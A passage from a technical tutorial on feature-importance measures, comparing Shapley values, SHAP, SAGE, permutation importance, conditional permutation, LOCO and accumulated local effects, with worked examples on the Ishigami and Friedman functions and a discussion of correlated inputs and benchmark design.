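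Marginal sampling gives no credit to an input that the model doesn't use, even if that input is correlated with one it does use. Datta, Sen and Zick illustrate this with a moving company whose hiring model uses the ability to lift weights but not gender. Women are hired less often, but replacing their recorded gender with random values doesn't change their hiring rate, so gender gets no credit. Conditional sampling could give gender some credit because gender carries information about lifting ability. These two methods gave different credit to body mass index in the mortality model described earlier.

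Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional sampling but simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to marginal sampling. Covert and colleagues do the same for SAGE and note that the results then describe the model's mechanism more than the information in each input. The next calculations use independent inputs, so both kinds of sampling give the same values.

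### Interactions in equal shares

With independent inputs, we don't need to go through every order. The average prediction given S is the mean plus all functional ANOVA pieces whose inputs are all in S. A piece with k inputs is therefore added when the last of them joins. Each is equally likely to be last, so each receives 1/k of the piece. An input's SHAP value is its own main effect, plus half of each two-way interaction involving it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, recommend this version to newcomers as more intuitive than the usual formula.

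The variances of the pieces add up too, so we can divide them the same way. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes the result as an input's first-order index plus an equal share of its interactions. A Shapley effect therefore lies between the first-order and total indices, and exactly halfway between them if all interactions involve only two inputs.

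In the Ishigami function, the only interaction is between x₁ and x₃, and it accounts for 0.244 of the variance. Each of the two inputs receives 0.122:

| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.314 | 0.436 | 0.558 |
| x₂ | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.122 | 0.244 |
| Sum | 0.756 | 1 | 1.244 |

*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) tests its estimates against the exact values for this function. The Shapley effect of x₂ is slightly larger than that of x₁, although x₁ has the larger total index. Increasing the constant 0.1 by 2% would reverse the order of the two Shapley effects. A test of Shapley estimates on this function should therefore check the values of these two effects, not their order.

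For the Friedman function, the Shapley effects are 0.235 for x₁ and x₂, 0.093 for x₃, 0.350 for x₄ and 0.087 for x₅. The other two indices give the same ranking.

Because Shapley effects split interactions equally among the inputs involved, they don't show whether an input acts alone or through interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and equal variance, both have Shapley effects of 0.5 for y = x₁ + x₂ and also for y = x₁x₂. First-order indices distinguish the two functions, since they are 0.5 for each input in the sum and 0 in the product. Enouen and Liu therefore suggest training an additive model, which has no interactions, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the black box, they consider SHAP values generally trustworthy for that data. An additive model could explain 92.5% of the variance of the Friedman function but only 75.6% of the variance of the Ishigami function,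 so SHAP values would leave out more about the Ishigami function.

### From single predictions to a global score

For the Ishigami function at x₁ = 1.0, x₂ = 0.5, x₃ = 2.0, the prediction is 3.80, which is 0.30 above the mean of 3.50. For x₁, the main effect is 2.48 and half of the interaction is −0.15, which gives a SHAP value of 2.33. The values for x₂ and x₃ are −1.89 and −0.15. The three values sum to 0.30, apart from rounding.

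Averaging such values over many cases doesn't give a global score, because every functional ANOVA piece averages to zero. Analysts usually average the absolute values instead. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, traces this score to later work by Lundberg and colleagues, who concluded that it estimated global importance better than three well-known alternatives.

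For the Ishigami function, the scores are 1.88 for x₁, 2.23 for x₂ and 0.66 for x₃. x₂ leads x₁ by 19%, compared with less than 2% for the Shapley effects. The lead is larger because SHAP values for x₁ are occasionally very large, when x₃ is near π or −π, and averaging without squaring gives these cases less weight. The mean spread of ICE curves favours x₂ for a similar reason.

The three scores sum to 4.77, which is neither the output variance (13.84) nor its square root (3.72). SHAP values add up to a meaningful total for each case only because positive and negative values can offset each other. For example, if f = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs average zero, the SHAP values for the case x₁ = x₂ = 1 are 1 and −1. They sum to zero, which is the difference between the prediction and the mean, but their absolute values sum to 2. Dividing each global score by the sum of the scores gives percentages,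 but these aren't percentages of the variance or the error.

If the inputs are independent, dividing the covariance between an input's SHAP values and the prediction by the output variance gives that input's Shapley effect. For the Ishigami function, the covariances are 6.03, 6.13 and 1.69, which add up to the output variance. The mean squares of the SHAP values add up to only 12.16, because SHAP splits the interaction equally between two inputs, and squaring the halves separately keeps only half of the interaction's variance.

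Ewald and colleagues note that the score based on absolute values uses only the model's predictions, not the observed outcomes. In the model that predicts x₁ + 0.3x₅, the irrelevant x₅ would get a positive score.

Främling objects that SHAP values measure influence relative to an average, not importance. He compares a linear model to a student's grade average, in which a course's importance is its number of credits. A student with an average grade in a course gets a SHAP value of zero for it, however many credits it carries. Averaging absolute SHAP values over students avoids these zeros, but the score still depends on how much grades vary, and would be zero for a course in which everyone got the same grade. This is a fault if we want to know what a course could contribute, but not if we want to know what makes students' averages differ.

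### What the calculation costs

An exact calculation needs the worth of all 2ᵈ subsets of the d inputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. If we average over 100 draws of the absent inputs for each subset, explaining a single prediction with twenty inputs takes about 105 million model evaluations.

We can reduce the cost by sampling orders at random. For SAGE, the procedure is:

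1. Draw a case and a random order of the inputs.
2. Start with the mean prediction and compute its squared error.
3. Add the next input in the order. Draw several sets of values for the inputs that are still absent, average the model's predictions, and compute the new error.
4. Record the fall in error for the input just added, and continue until all inputs are present.
5. Repeat for many cases and orders, and average the results for each input.

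For SHAP, we keep the same case and record changes in the prediction instead of the error. Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If step 3 uses few draws, random variation in the averaged prediction adds to the error, as it does in permutation importance.

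When the same approach divides the variance among independent inputs, each input contributes its first-order part if it joins first and its total part if it joins last. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out that algorithms for Shapley effects therefore also provide the first-order and total indices.

### Shapley values by regression

KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates the SHAP values of all inputs at once with a weighted linear regression. Each row of data represents a subset of the inputs, with a 1 for each input that is present and a 0 for each one that is absent. The outcome is the average prediction given that subset, and the fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. Each subset has the weight

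(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten inputs, a subset of one or nine inputs has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has a weight of 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP treats these two as constraints, so the fit must match the mean prediction and the actual prediction exactly.

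For the Ishigami case above, all subsets of one or two inputs have the same weight:

| Known inputs | Average prediction minus 3.50 | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| x₂ | −1.89 | −1.89 |
| x₃ | 0 | −0.15 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| x₂ and x₃ | −1.89 | −2.04 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The fit is off by 0.15 for four of the subsets, because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce an interaction. No other three numbers with the same total would give a smaller sum of squared errors.

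With many inputs, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer model evaluations than estimating each input's value separately by sampling.

The method builds on LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a prediction by creating altered versions of the case, obtaining the model's predictions for them, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. LIME gives more weight to versions that resemble the original and can penalise complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weights, which are chosen by rule of thumb, don't produce Shapley values, so the contributions may not add up to the prediction. Enouen and Liu trace the regression form of the Shapley value to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

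### Credit for inputs that add nothing new

With independent inputs, a Shapley effect is zero exactly when the total index is zero. With dependent inputs, an input can receive credit even if it adds nothing once the others are known. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate this with a chain in which each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise:

x₁ → x₂ → x₃ → y.

Let x₁ and each noise term have variance 1. The output then has variance 4, of which the inputs can explain 3. The best prediction from x₁ alone reduces the expected squared error by 1, from x₂ alone by 2, and from x₃ alone by 3. Once we know a later input, the earlier ones do not improve the prediction, so the worth of a subset depends only on its latest member in the chain.

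| Order of joining | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Together, x₁ and x₂ receive 39% of the credit, although x₃ alone predicts y as well as all three inputs do. An analyst who kept every input with a positive Shapley value would keep two that she doesn't need.

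This credit comes from how the example treats absent inputs, which is equivalent to conditional sampling. The best model's prediction is just x₃, so marginal sampling would give values of 0, 0 and 3.

Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average over orders with the minimum. Their measure, MinShap, takes the smallest number in each column, so x₁ and x₂ score 0 and x₃ scores 1. It relies on an assumption they call null monotonicity, which means that if an input adds nothing to some subset, it also adds nothing to any larger subset containing that subset. Under this assumption, MinShap is zero exactly when LOCO is zero. They prefer MinShap to LOCO because they expect evidence from many subsets to give more stable selections.

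Pure interactions violate the assumption. In f = x₁x₂, each input explains none of the variance on its own but all of it once the other is known. The minimum is therefore 0 for both inputs, so MinShap discards them even though the output depends on both. Raskutti and colleagues observed this in simulations with products and parity functions. Zheng and Raskutti's proof excludes such functions by assuming that variables are independent only when no causal path connects them. Parity functions violate this assumption because each input affects the output but is independent of it.

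Taking a minimum also makes MinShap sensitive to noise. The smallest of many estimates of an input's contribution, one for each order, tends to be too low, so with little data the measure can miss relevant inputs. Because the scores are rarely exactly zero, analysts also need a cutoff, which Zheng and Raskutti base on a significance level. Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, avoid a cutoff on the scores by checking whether a subset reaches a set share of the full model's performance, 95% by default. They mark an input as harmful if adding it to any subset that meets this standard makes the subset fall short. Their method is meant to find inputs to delete, and an unmarked input may still be irrelevant.

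Whether x₁ deserves credit depends on what we want to know. Raising x₁ by one unit raises y by one unit, so x₁ is causally relevant and matters to anyone who wants to change y. The earlier inputs also help predict y when x₃ is expensive to measure or not yet known. Covert and colleagues likewise say that crediting inputs the model doesn't use may sometimes be desirable.

Even so, Shapley values don't measure causal effects. Raising any of the three inputs by one unit raises y by the same amount, but their Shapley values range from 2/6 to 11/6. With conditional sampling, the barometer from the earlier example would also get a nonzero Shapley value, although it has no effect on the rain.

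## What goes wrong when the inputs are correlated?

In real data, inputs are usually correlated. Large houses, for example, tend to have more rooms. Marginal and conditional sampling give the same results if inputs are independent, but if they are correlated we have to choose between the two, and either can mislead. Marginal sampling, which ordinary shuffling uses, requires predictions at combinations of inputs unlike any in the data. Conditional sampling avoids these combinations, but it gives an input little influence if other inputs provide the same information.

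### Predictions far from the data

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 and is larger than 1.34 in only about one case in 370. To compute permutation importance, we shuffle x₁. The gap then has a standard deviation of 1.41 and is larger than 1.34 in about a third of cases, so many predictions are at points where the model had almost no training data. This is extrapolation, and a good fit on ordinary test data doesn't show how accurate these predictions are.

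Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, examined how random forests and neural networks predict away from the training data. They trained 100 of each on data in which the output was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ but had no effect. A tree predicts by averaging the outputs of the training cases in a rectangular region. If a point has a high x₁ and a low x₂, some trees average cases with a similar x₁ and others average cases with a similar x₂. The forest's predictions away from the data therefore depend on x₂, and shuffling x₂ increases the error. The neural networks disagreed with each other much more away from the data than near it, and this variation can also make an input look important.

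A model can fail much more severely. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston house price data, and it explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, which is that input's importance score. The variance of the prices is only 84, so with independent inputs even a perfect model couldn't give a score above 169. When they allowed only realistic replacement values, the score fell to 0.72.

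Shapley values with marginal sampling have the same problem. In thousands of dollars, one house was worth 8.8 and the regression predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value of its property tax rate was 448. This happened because the calculation used the regression's predictions for unrealistic versions of the house, including a predicted price of around −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, because forests average observed outputs and so can't predict a price outside the range of the training data.

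Extrapolation doesn't explain all of the extra importance that correlated inputs receive. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated a linear output with 12 inputs. The first four had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0 and correlations of 0.9 with each other. The next four had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were independent. When several inputs were available for the first split, the trees split on x₄, which has no effect, more often than on x₅, which has a large one. This is because the first split depends only on each input's own association with the output, and the covariance with the output is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 for x₄ but only −5 for x₅. The forests do use x₄, so a positive score for it describes them correctly, even though x₄ has no effect in the formula.

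### Shuffling among similar cases

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation to separate an input's own contribution from that of its correlates. In their example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality because they treat more serious cases. The association disappears when we compare only equally ill patients. Conditional permutation makes a similar comparison by exchanging an input's values only among similar cases.

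Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the procedure for a random forest:

1. Test how strongly each other input is associated with xⱼ, and keep those whose association passes a chosen threshold.
2. For each tree, collect all the values at which it splits the inputs kept in step 1, and use them to divide the cases into cells.
3. Shuffle xⱼ only among cases in the same cell.
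4. Compute the rise in prediction error, as in ordinary permutation importance.

A stricter threshold leaves fewer inputs to condition on, which brings the result closer to that of ordinary shuffling. Debeer and Strobl suggest choosing the threshold to suit the research question.

A second version works for any model:

1. Train another model to predict xⱼ from all the other inputs.
2. Subtract these predictions from the actual values of xⱼ to get the residuals.
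3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases.
4. Add each case's new residual to its predicted xⱼ, and use the sum as the replacement value.
5. Compute the rise in the original model's error.

In the example with a correlation of 0.9, a case with x₂ = 2 has a predicted x₁ of 1.8, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.44. Most replacement values are therefore between 0.9 and 2.7. Ordinary shuffling could give this case an x₁ of −2.

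Shuffling the residuals gives the right distribution only if they are independent of the other inputs. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this independence holds for jointly normal inputs but is a restrictive assumption in general. Borgonovo and colleagues tried the method on two strongly correlated inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and some replacement values fell outside that range. To fix this, they convert every input to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal. Software such as *xplainfi* offers other ways to draw the replacement values, including tree-based ones.

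Dividing the cases into cells becomes difficult when there are many inputs to condition on. Each cell needs enough cases to shuffle, so the cells have to be large, and the cases within a cell may then differ quite a bit.

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or retraining instead of ordinary shuffling. We can retrain the model without the input, as LOCO does, or after shuffling the input, which keeps the number of inputs the same. They prove that for linear models all these methods measure essentially the same thing, apart from a factor of two. Each recommended method requires fitting at least one additional model, either of the output or of the input in question.

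### Influence that shrinks

With a perfect model, LOCO and half the conditional permutation importance both still equal the total part, E[Var(f | all inputs except xⱼ)], when the inputs are correlated. But a correlated xⱼ can vary only a little once we know the other inputs, so the total part is small even if the function depends strongly on xⱼ.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show this with the function

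f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃,

where all inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ, and x₃ is independent of both. The total parts are β₁²(1 − ρ²), β₂²(1 − ρ²) and β₃². The table gives the values for several measures when ρ = 0.9, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 0.5. For the Shapley rows, it uses the mean of the squared SHAP values.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ (unused) | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
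| Half of permutation importance | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley, marginal sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total part (LOCO, half of conditional permutation importance) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley, conditional sampling | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| First-order part | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The coefficient of x₁ is twice that of x₃, but x₁ has the smaller total part, 0.19 compared with 0.25, because x₂ accounts for 81% of the variance of x₁. The total part of x₁ falls below that of x₃ when ρ, the correlation between x₁ and x₂, exceeds 0.866. Zhu and Apley call 0.19 and 0.25 total indices. As shares of the output variance of 1.25, they would be 0.15 and 0.20.

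As in the earlier chain example, conditional Shapley values give credit to an input, here x₂, that adds nothing new. x₂ contributes 0.9x₂, the best prediction from it, if it is added before x₁, and nothing if it is added after. The average is 0.45x₂, and its mean square is 0.20, nearly as large as the score for x₃. The first two rows of the table look better only because the calculation uses the exact function, which extrapolates correctly, whereas a fitted model might not.

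Shrinkage is more serious if the function uses both correlated inputs. With β₂ = 1, the total parts are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.25, so x₁ and x₂ both rank below x₃. But together x₁ and x₂ account for 94% of the output variance, so an analyst who removed both because of their low scores would lose almost everything the model can predict. Hooker and Mentch call this shrinkage a compensation effect and suggest detecting it by removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together and retraining the model.

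The methods also differed greatly on real data on hourly bicycle rentals. In a random forest, temperature ranked as important when it was shuffled, but as quite unimportant when the forest was retrained after shuffling. The data also record how warm it feels, which is probably a close substitute for measured temperature.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in 2020 as an alternative to partial dependence. ALE moves an input a short distance in each case and adds up the changes in the prediction, whereas partial dependence moves the input across its whole range.

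1. Divide the range of xⱼ into K intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, set xⱼ to the upper end of its interval and then to the lower end, leave the other inputs unchanged, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right to get a curve, and shift it so that its mean is zero.
5. Use the variance of the curve as the main-effect score.

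This takes two predictions for each case and input, whatever the number of intervals.

Taking differences within each case prevents other inputs from contributing to the score. In the linear example with β₂ = 0, cases with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁, so the average prediction rises by 0.9 for each unit of x₂, which produces the first-order part of 0.81. But changing x₂ in any one case doesn't change the prediction, so the ALE curve for x₂ is flat. If an input appears only in a separate term of the function, its ALE score is the variance of that term, regardless of its correlation with other inputs. In the example, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.25.

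ALE curves, like partial dependence curves, are averages, so they can hide interactions. Zhu and Apley's path-based measure therefore keeps the individual differences. It links one difference from each interval into a path, adds up the differences along the path to form a curve, and repeats this until it has used every difference. The score is the variance over all the curves.

One example is f = x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), with independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. Dividing 30 cases into five intervals of x₁ gives six differences per interval and therefore six curves. The curves would be identical without the last term, which makes the slope in x₁ equal to 2x₂ and so spreads them out. In the population, the average curve has a variance of 1/12, while the variance over all the curves is 1/9, which equals the total contribution of x₁ to the variance of f, including its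 interaction with x₂.

The score depends on which differences we link. The simplest method puts the smallest difference from every interval in one path, the next smallest in another, and so on. If the model's predictions are noisy, this groups negative errors in some paths and positive errors in others, which makes the score too high. The score can also be too high without noise. For x₃ in the Ishigami function, it is 5.27, although the total part is 3.37. This happens because the output falls and then rises with x₃ in some cases and rises and then falls in others, and linking by size joins the falling half of one kind to the falling half of the other.

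Zhu and Apley's preferred version links similar cases into paths. It repeatedly splits the cases in all intervals on one of the other inputs, until each group has one case per interval. For each split, it chooses the input that best separates large differences from small ones. If the paths for x₃ in the Ishigami function kept x₁ exactly constant, the score would be 3.37.

ALE stays close to the data only if its intervals are narrow compared with how much the input varies when the others are fixed. If two inputs are exact copies, changing one without the other by any amount produces a combination that never occurs.

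Accumulating the differences across intervals also matters in an ALE score. Borgonovo and colleagues tested a different ALE score that skips this step and averages the squared differences over single intervals. For a linear effect, doubling the number of equal intervals divides this score by four. In their simulation with two correlated inputs, both the scores and the ranking were far from those given by the total indices, which they took as correct.

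### Testing the path-based measure

Zhu and Apley compared their measure with ordinary shuffling and marginal Shapley values in two simulations. They reported the square root of each score, which has the same units as the output.

In Example 5, the output is x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.97. In each of 100 repetitions, 200 cases were drawn, a neural network was trained on them, and the scores were computed. The two terms have almost the same variance, so the inputs should have similar scores.

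| Measure | x₁, mean (SD) | x₂, mean (SD) | Most unequal pair of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based, similar cases linked | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Permutation importance | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |
| Shapley, marginal sampling | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689 and 0.005 |

On average, all three measures gave the inputs similar scores. In individual datasets, permutation importance and Shapley values varied much more, and in one dataset the Shapley values gave x₂ almost no influence. The average permutation scores were 15% to 20% above the formula's exact values of 0.414 and 0.429.

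Zhu and Apley attribute the extra variation to extrapolation. Networks trained on different samples can behave very differently away from the data, so some of the variation may describe the networks correctly, but it is error if the goal is to describe the formula.

Example 6 has 10,000 cases and four inputs, one of them irrelevant. The output is

4x₁ + 3.87x₂² + 2.97 s(x₃) + 13.86(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + noise,

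where s is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. All inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Zhu and Apley chose the constants so that all four terms have a variance of about 4/3. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.9, between x₁ and x₃ it is 0.2, and x₁ and x₂ are independent. They trained a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest, all with a cross-validated R² near 0.97. The table adds exact values, calculated from the formula.

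| Measure and input | Exact | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, x₁ | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Permutation, x₂ | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Permutation, x₃ | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| Shapley, x₁ | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Shapley, x₂ | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Shapley, x₃ | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Path-based, x₁ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
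| Path-based, x₂ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Path-based, x₃ | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 |

Shapley values ranked x₃ last of the three relevant inputs with the neural network and first with the random forest, although the two models predict equally well. The path-based measure ranked x₃ last with every model. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on new data with independent inputs, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network. This supports the explanation that extrapolation caused the disagreement in the Shapley rankings. The table shows results for a single dataset, but Zhu and Apley report that scores varied little between datasets this large.

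The path-based measure was also quick to compute, taking up to about three seconds per input on a laptop in both this example and a real one with 17,333 cases. Permutation importance with 50 shuffles took 10 seconds to a minute, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes.

The designed answer in both examples follows from two properties that Zhu and Apley consider desirable. An unused input should score zero, and an input in a separate term should score the variance of that term. They designed their own measure to have both properties and proved that it has the second. The simulations therefore show how accurately a measure estimates influence defined this way, but they can't show that the definition is right.

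Shuffling and marginal Shapley values also have both properties when the model is exact, apart from the factor of two, so the comparison with them is fair. Conditional measures lack these properties, and Zhu and Apley leave them out of the simulations because they consider them inappropriate. In Example 6, the other inputs account for roughly 84% of the variation in x₂ but only 21% of that in x₁. A conditional measure would therefore rank x₁ well ahead of x₂, which would be an error according to the designed answer.

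### Removing the effect of correlation

Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman also regard the shrinkage as a distortion. Reyero Lobo and colleagues summarise the axioms that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed for importance measures. One requires an input's score to stay the same if we make the input independent of the others without changing the function. Another requires an input's score in a linear function to equal its squared coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated LOCO computes the total part as if the input were independent of the others. In the linear example, this gives scores of 1, 0 and 0.25.

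To compute decorrelated LOCO, we need to know the function at independently drawn combinations of inputs, and the data contain few of these when the correlation is high. Decorrelated LOCO therefore removes the shrinkage but brings back the extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues equate ordinary permutation importance, for a perfect model, with twice decorrelated LOCO. This equality holds for additive functions but can fail when inputs interact. For f = x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, half the permutation importance is 1.81, while the total part with independent inputs is 1. They differ because shuffling makes the replacement values independent, but x₁ and x₂ are still correlated in the original cases used for comparison.

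*Disentangled Feature Importance* instead transforms the correlated inputs into independent ones, measures the importance of these, and passes the scores back to the original inputs. Many sets of independent variables contain the same information but split the importance differently, and the function alone doesn't determine which split is right. Suppose f = x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If we keep x₁ and replace x₂ with the part of it that can't be predicted from x₁, x₁ receives all the importance. If we keep x₂ and replace x₁ with the part that can't be predicted from x₂, x₂ receives 81%. A transformation that treats the two inputs alike gives 72% to the new variable closer to x₁ and 28% to the one closer to x₂.

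*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) instead scores an input by training a forest without that input or any of its correlates, adding the input back, and measuring the gain in accuracy. This keeps correlates from masking the input. With the best possible predictions in the linear example, x₁ would score 1 instead of 0.19. However, the unused x₂ would score 0.81, because it is a good substitute when x₁ is absent. The method suits someone who wants to find every useful predictor, but it doesn't show which of two correlated inputs the formula contains.

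### What should a correlated input score?

Hooker and Mentch, who published a later version of their paper with Siyu Zhou in 2021, consider extrapolation the more serious problem. Zhu and Apley consider the shrinkage just as serious, because the correlation in the training data may not last. If β₁ = β₂ = 1 and ρ = −0.9, the two effects nearly cancel and x₁ + x₂ has a variance of only 0.2. Any measure whose values are nonnegative and add up to the output variance must give both inputs low scores. Yet anyone who could change x₁ alone would see a large effect. This argument is good if the fitted coefficients are reliable, but changing x₁ alone would also take the model outside its training data, where its predictions may be wrong.

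Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a minimal requirement that is compatible with both views. An input should score zero if and only if it adds no information once the other inputs are known. If the model is exact, the noise is additive and no input is an exact function of the others, LOCO, conditional permutation and ordinary shuffling all meet this requirement, but conditional Shapley values don't. For example, when two normal inputs have a correlation of 0.6 and the output depends only on the first, conditional SAGE assigns 18% of the credit to the second. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found positive scores for such an input in simulations with 10,000 cases.

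The requirement doesn't determine how large the other scores should be. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use house prices to argue that no single answer suits every purpose. The number of rooms and the floor area contain much of the same information, so someone interested in what each input adds might want to discount both, while someone looking for useful predictors might not. They therefore reject the claim that a good measure must always ignore correlation.

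When inputs are correlated, the same test function can have two different expected answers, depending on how influence is defined. Borgonovo and colleagues used a linear test function, originally from Hooker and colleagues, in which five inputs have equal coefficients and two of those five have a correlation of 0.9. All five are equally influential if influence is judged by the coefficients, but the total index, which Borgonovo and colleagues treat as correct, gives each of the two correlated inputs about a fifth of the influence of each of the other three.

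*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations in which shuffling gave correlated inputs a larger share of the importance when the inputs were associated with the outcome, but showed no bias when no inputs were. Whether the larger share is an error depends on the application. In genetic studies it can be useful, because high scores for a group of neighbouring markers may help locate the relevant variant on the genome.

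Chen and colleagues distinguish being true to the model from being true to the data, and they tested both aims with Shapley values. To test the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and set them to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they computed the Shapley values with marginal sampling than with conditional sampling. Conditional sampling gave some credit to inputs that the model barely used or didn't use at all, and changing those inputs had little effect on the prediction.

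For the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 genes. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, which may include genes that affect the response. Conditional sampling can still credit those genes because they are correlated with the ones the model kept.

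The same spreading of credit was a fault in the linear example, because the model was exact and the credit went to an input that had no effect. It helped in the gene simulation because the model had left out inputs that had an effect. Changing the model can also help. When Chen and colleagues repeated the simulation with an elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated inputs, the model itself spread the credit, even with marginal sampling.

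## How is a comparison on synthetic functions built and scored?

To compare influence measures on synthetic functions, we choose a function, the distribution of its inputs, the number of irrelevant inputs, the amount of noise and the sample size. We also decide whether to apply the measures to the function itself or to a fitted model, how often to repeat the test, and how many function evaluations to allow. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) warn in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* that the results depend on such choices, and that most comparisons vary only one, usually the number of evaluations.

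### Choosing the function

The function determines which kinds of influence a measure has to detect. The table lists common ways to make that influence hard to detect. All inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the third column gives the squared Pearson correlation between x₁ and the output.

| Feature | Example | Squared correlation | What it makes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if x₁ > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | measures based on slopes, because the slope is zero except at the jump |
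| Periodic term | sin(2πkx₁), with k full waves | 0.61/k² | measures that use a coarse grid or few classes |
| Quadratic term | (x₁ − 0.5)² | 0 | measures that look for a steady rise or fall |
| Product | (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) | 0 | first-order indices and partial dependence |
| Parity | sign(x₁ − 0.5) · sign(x₂ − 0.5) | 0 | every measure that examines one input at a time |
| Duplicate inputs | ½x₁ + ½x₂, where x₂ is a copy of x₁ | 1 | LOCO and conditional permutation, which give both inputs zero |

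Calling a test function nonlinear or interacting doesn't tell us how difficult it is, because small changes to its formula can make it much easier. Replacing (x₁ − 0.5)² with x₁² raises the squared correlation from 0 to 0.94, because the curve no longer turns within the range of the input. Interaction accounts for only 14% of the variance of x₁x₂, compared with 100% for the centred product in the table. Correlation detects a periodic term with one wave fairly easily, but with five waves the squared correlation is 0.02.

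Raskutti and colleagues put most of these features into separate functions. Their ten designs include a linear function, a quadratic function, products, parity, near-copies and chains of inputs. Each design has six inputs with a chosen role and twelve irrelevant ones. If a measure fails on one design, we can usually tell which feature caused the failure. The Friedman function mixes several features, so a single score for it is harder to interpret.

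### The g-function and its weights

Sobol' g-function, which appeared earlier in a test of first-order estimates, lets us set the influence of each input separately:

f = product over all inputs of (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ)/(1 + aᵢ).

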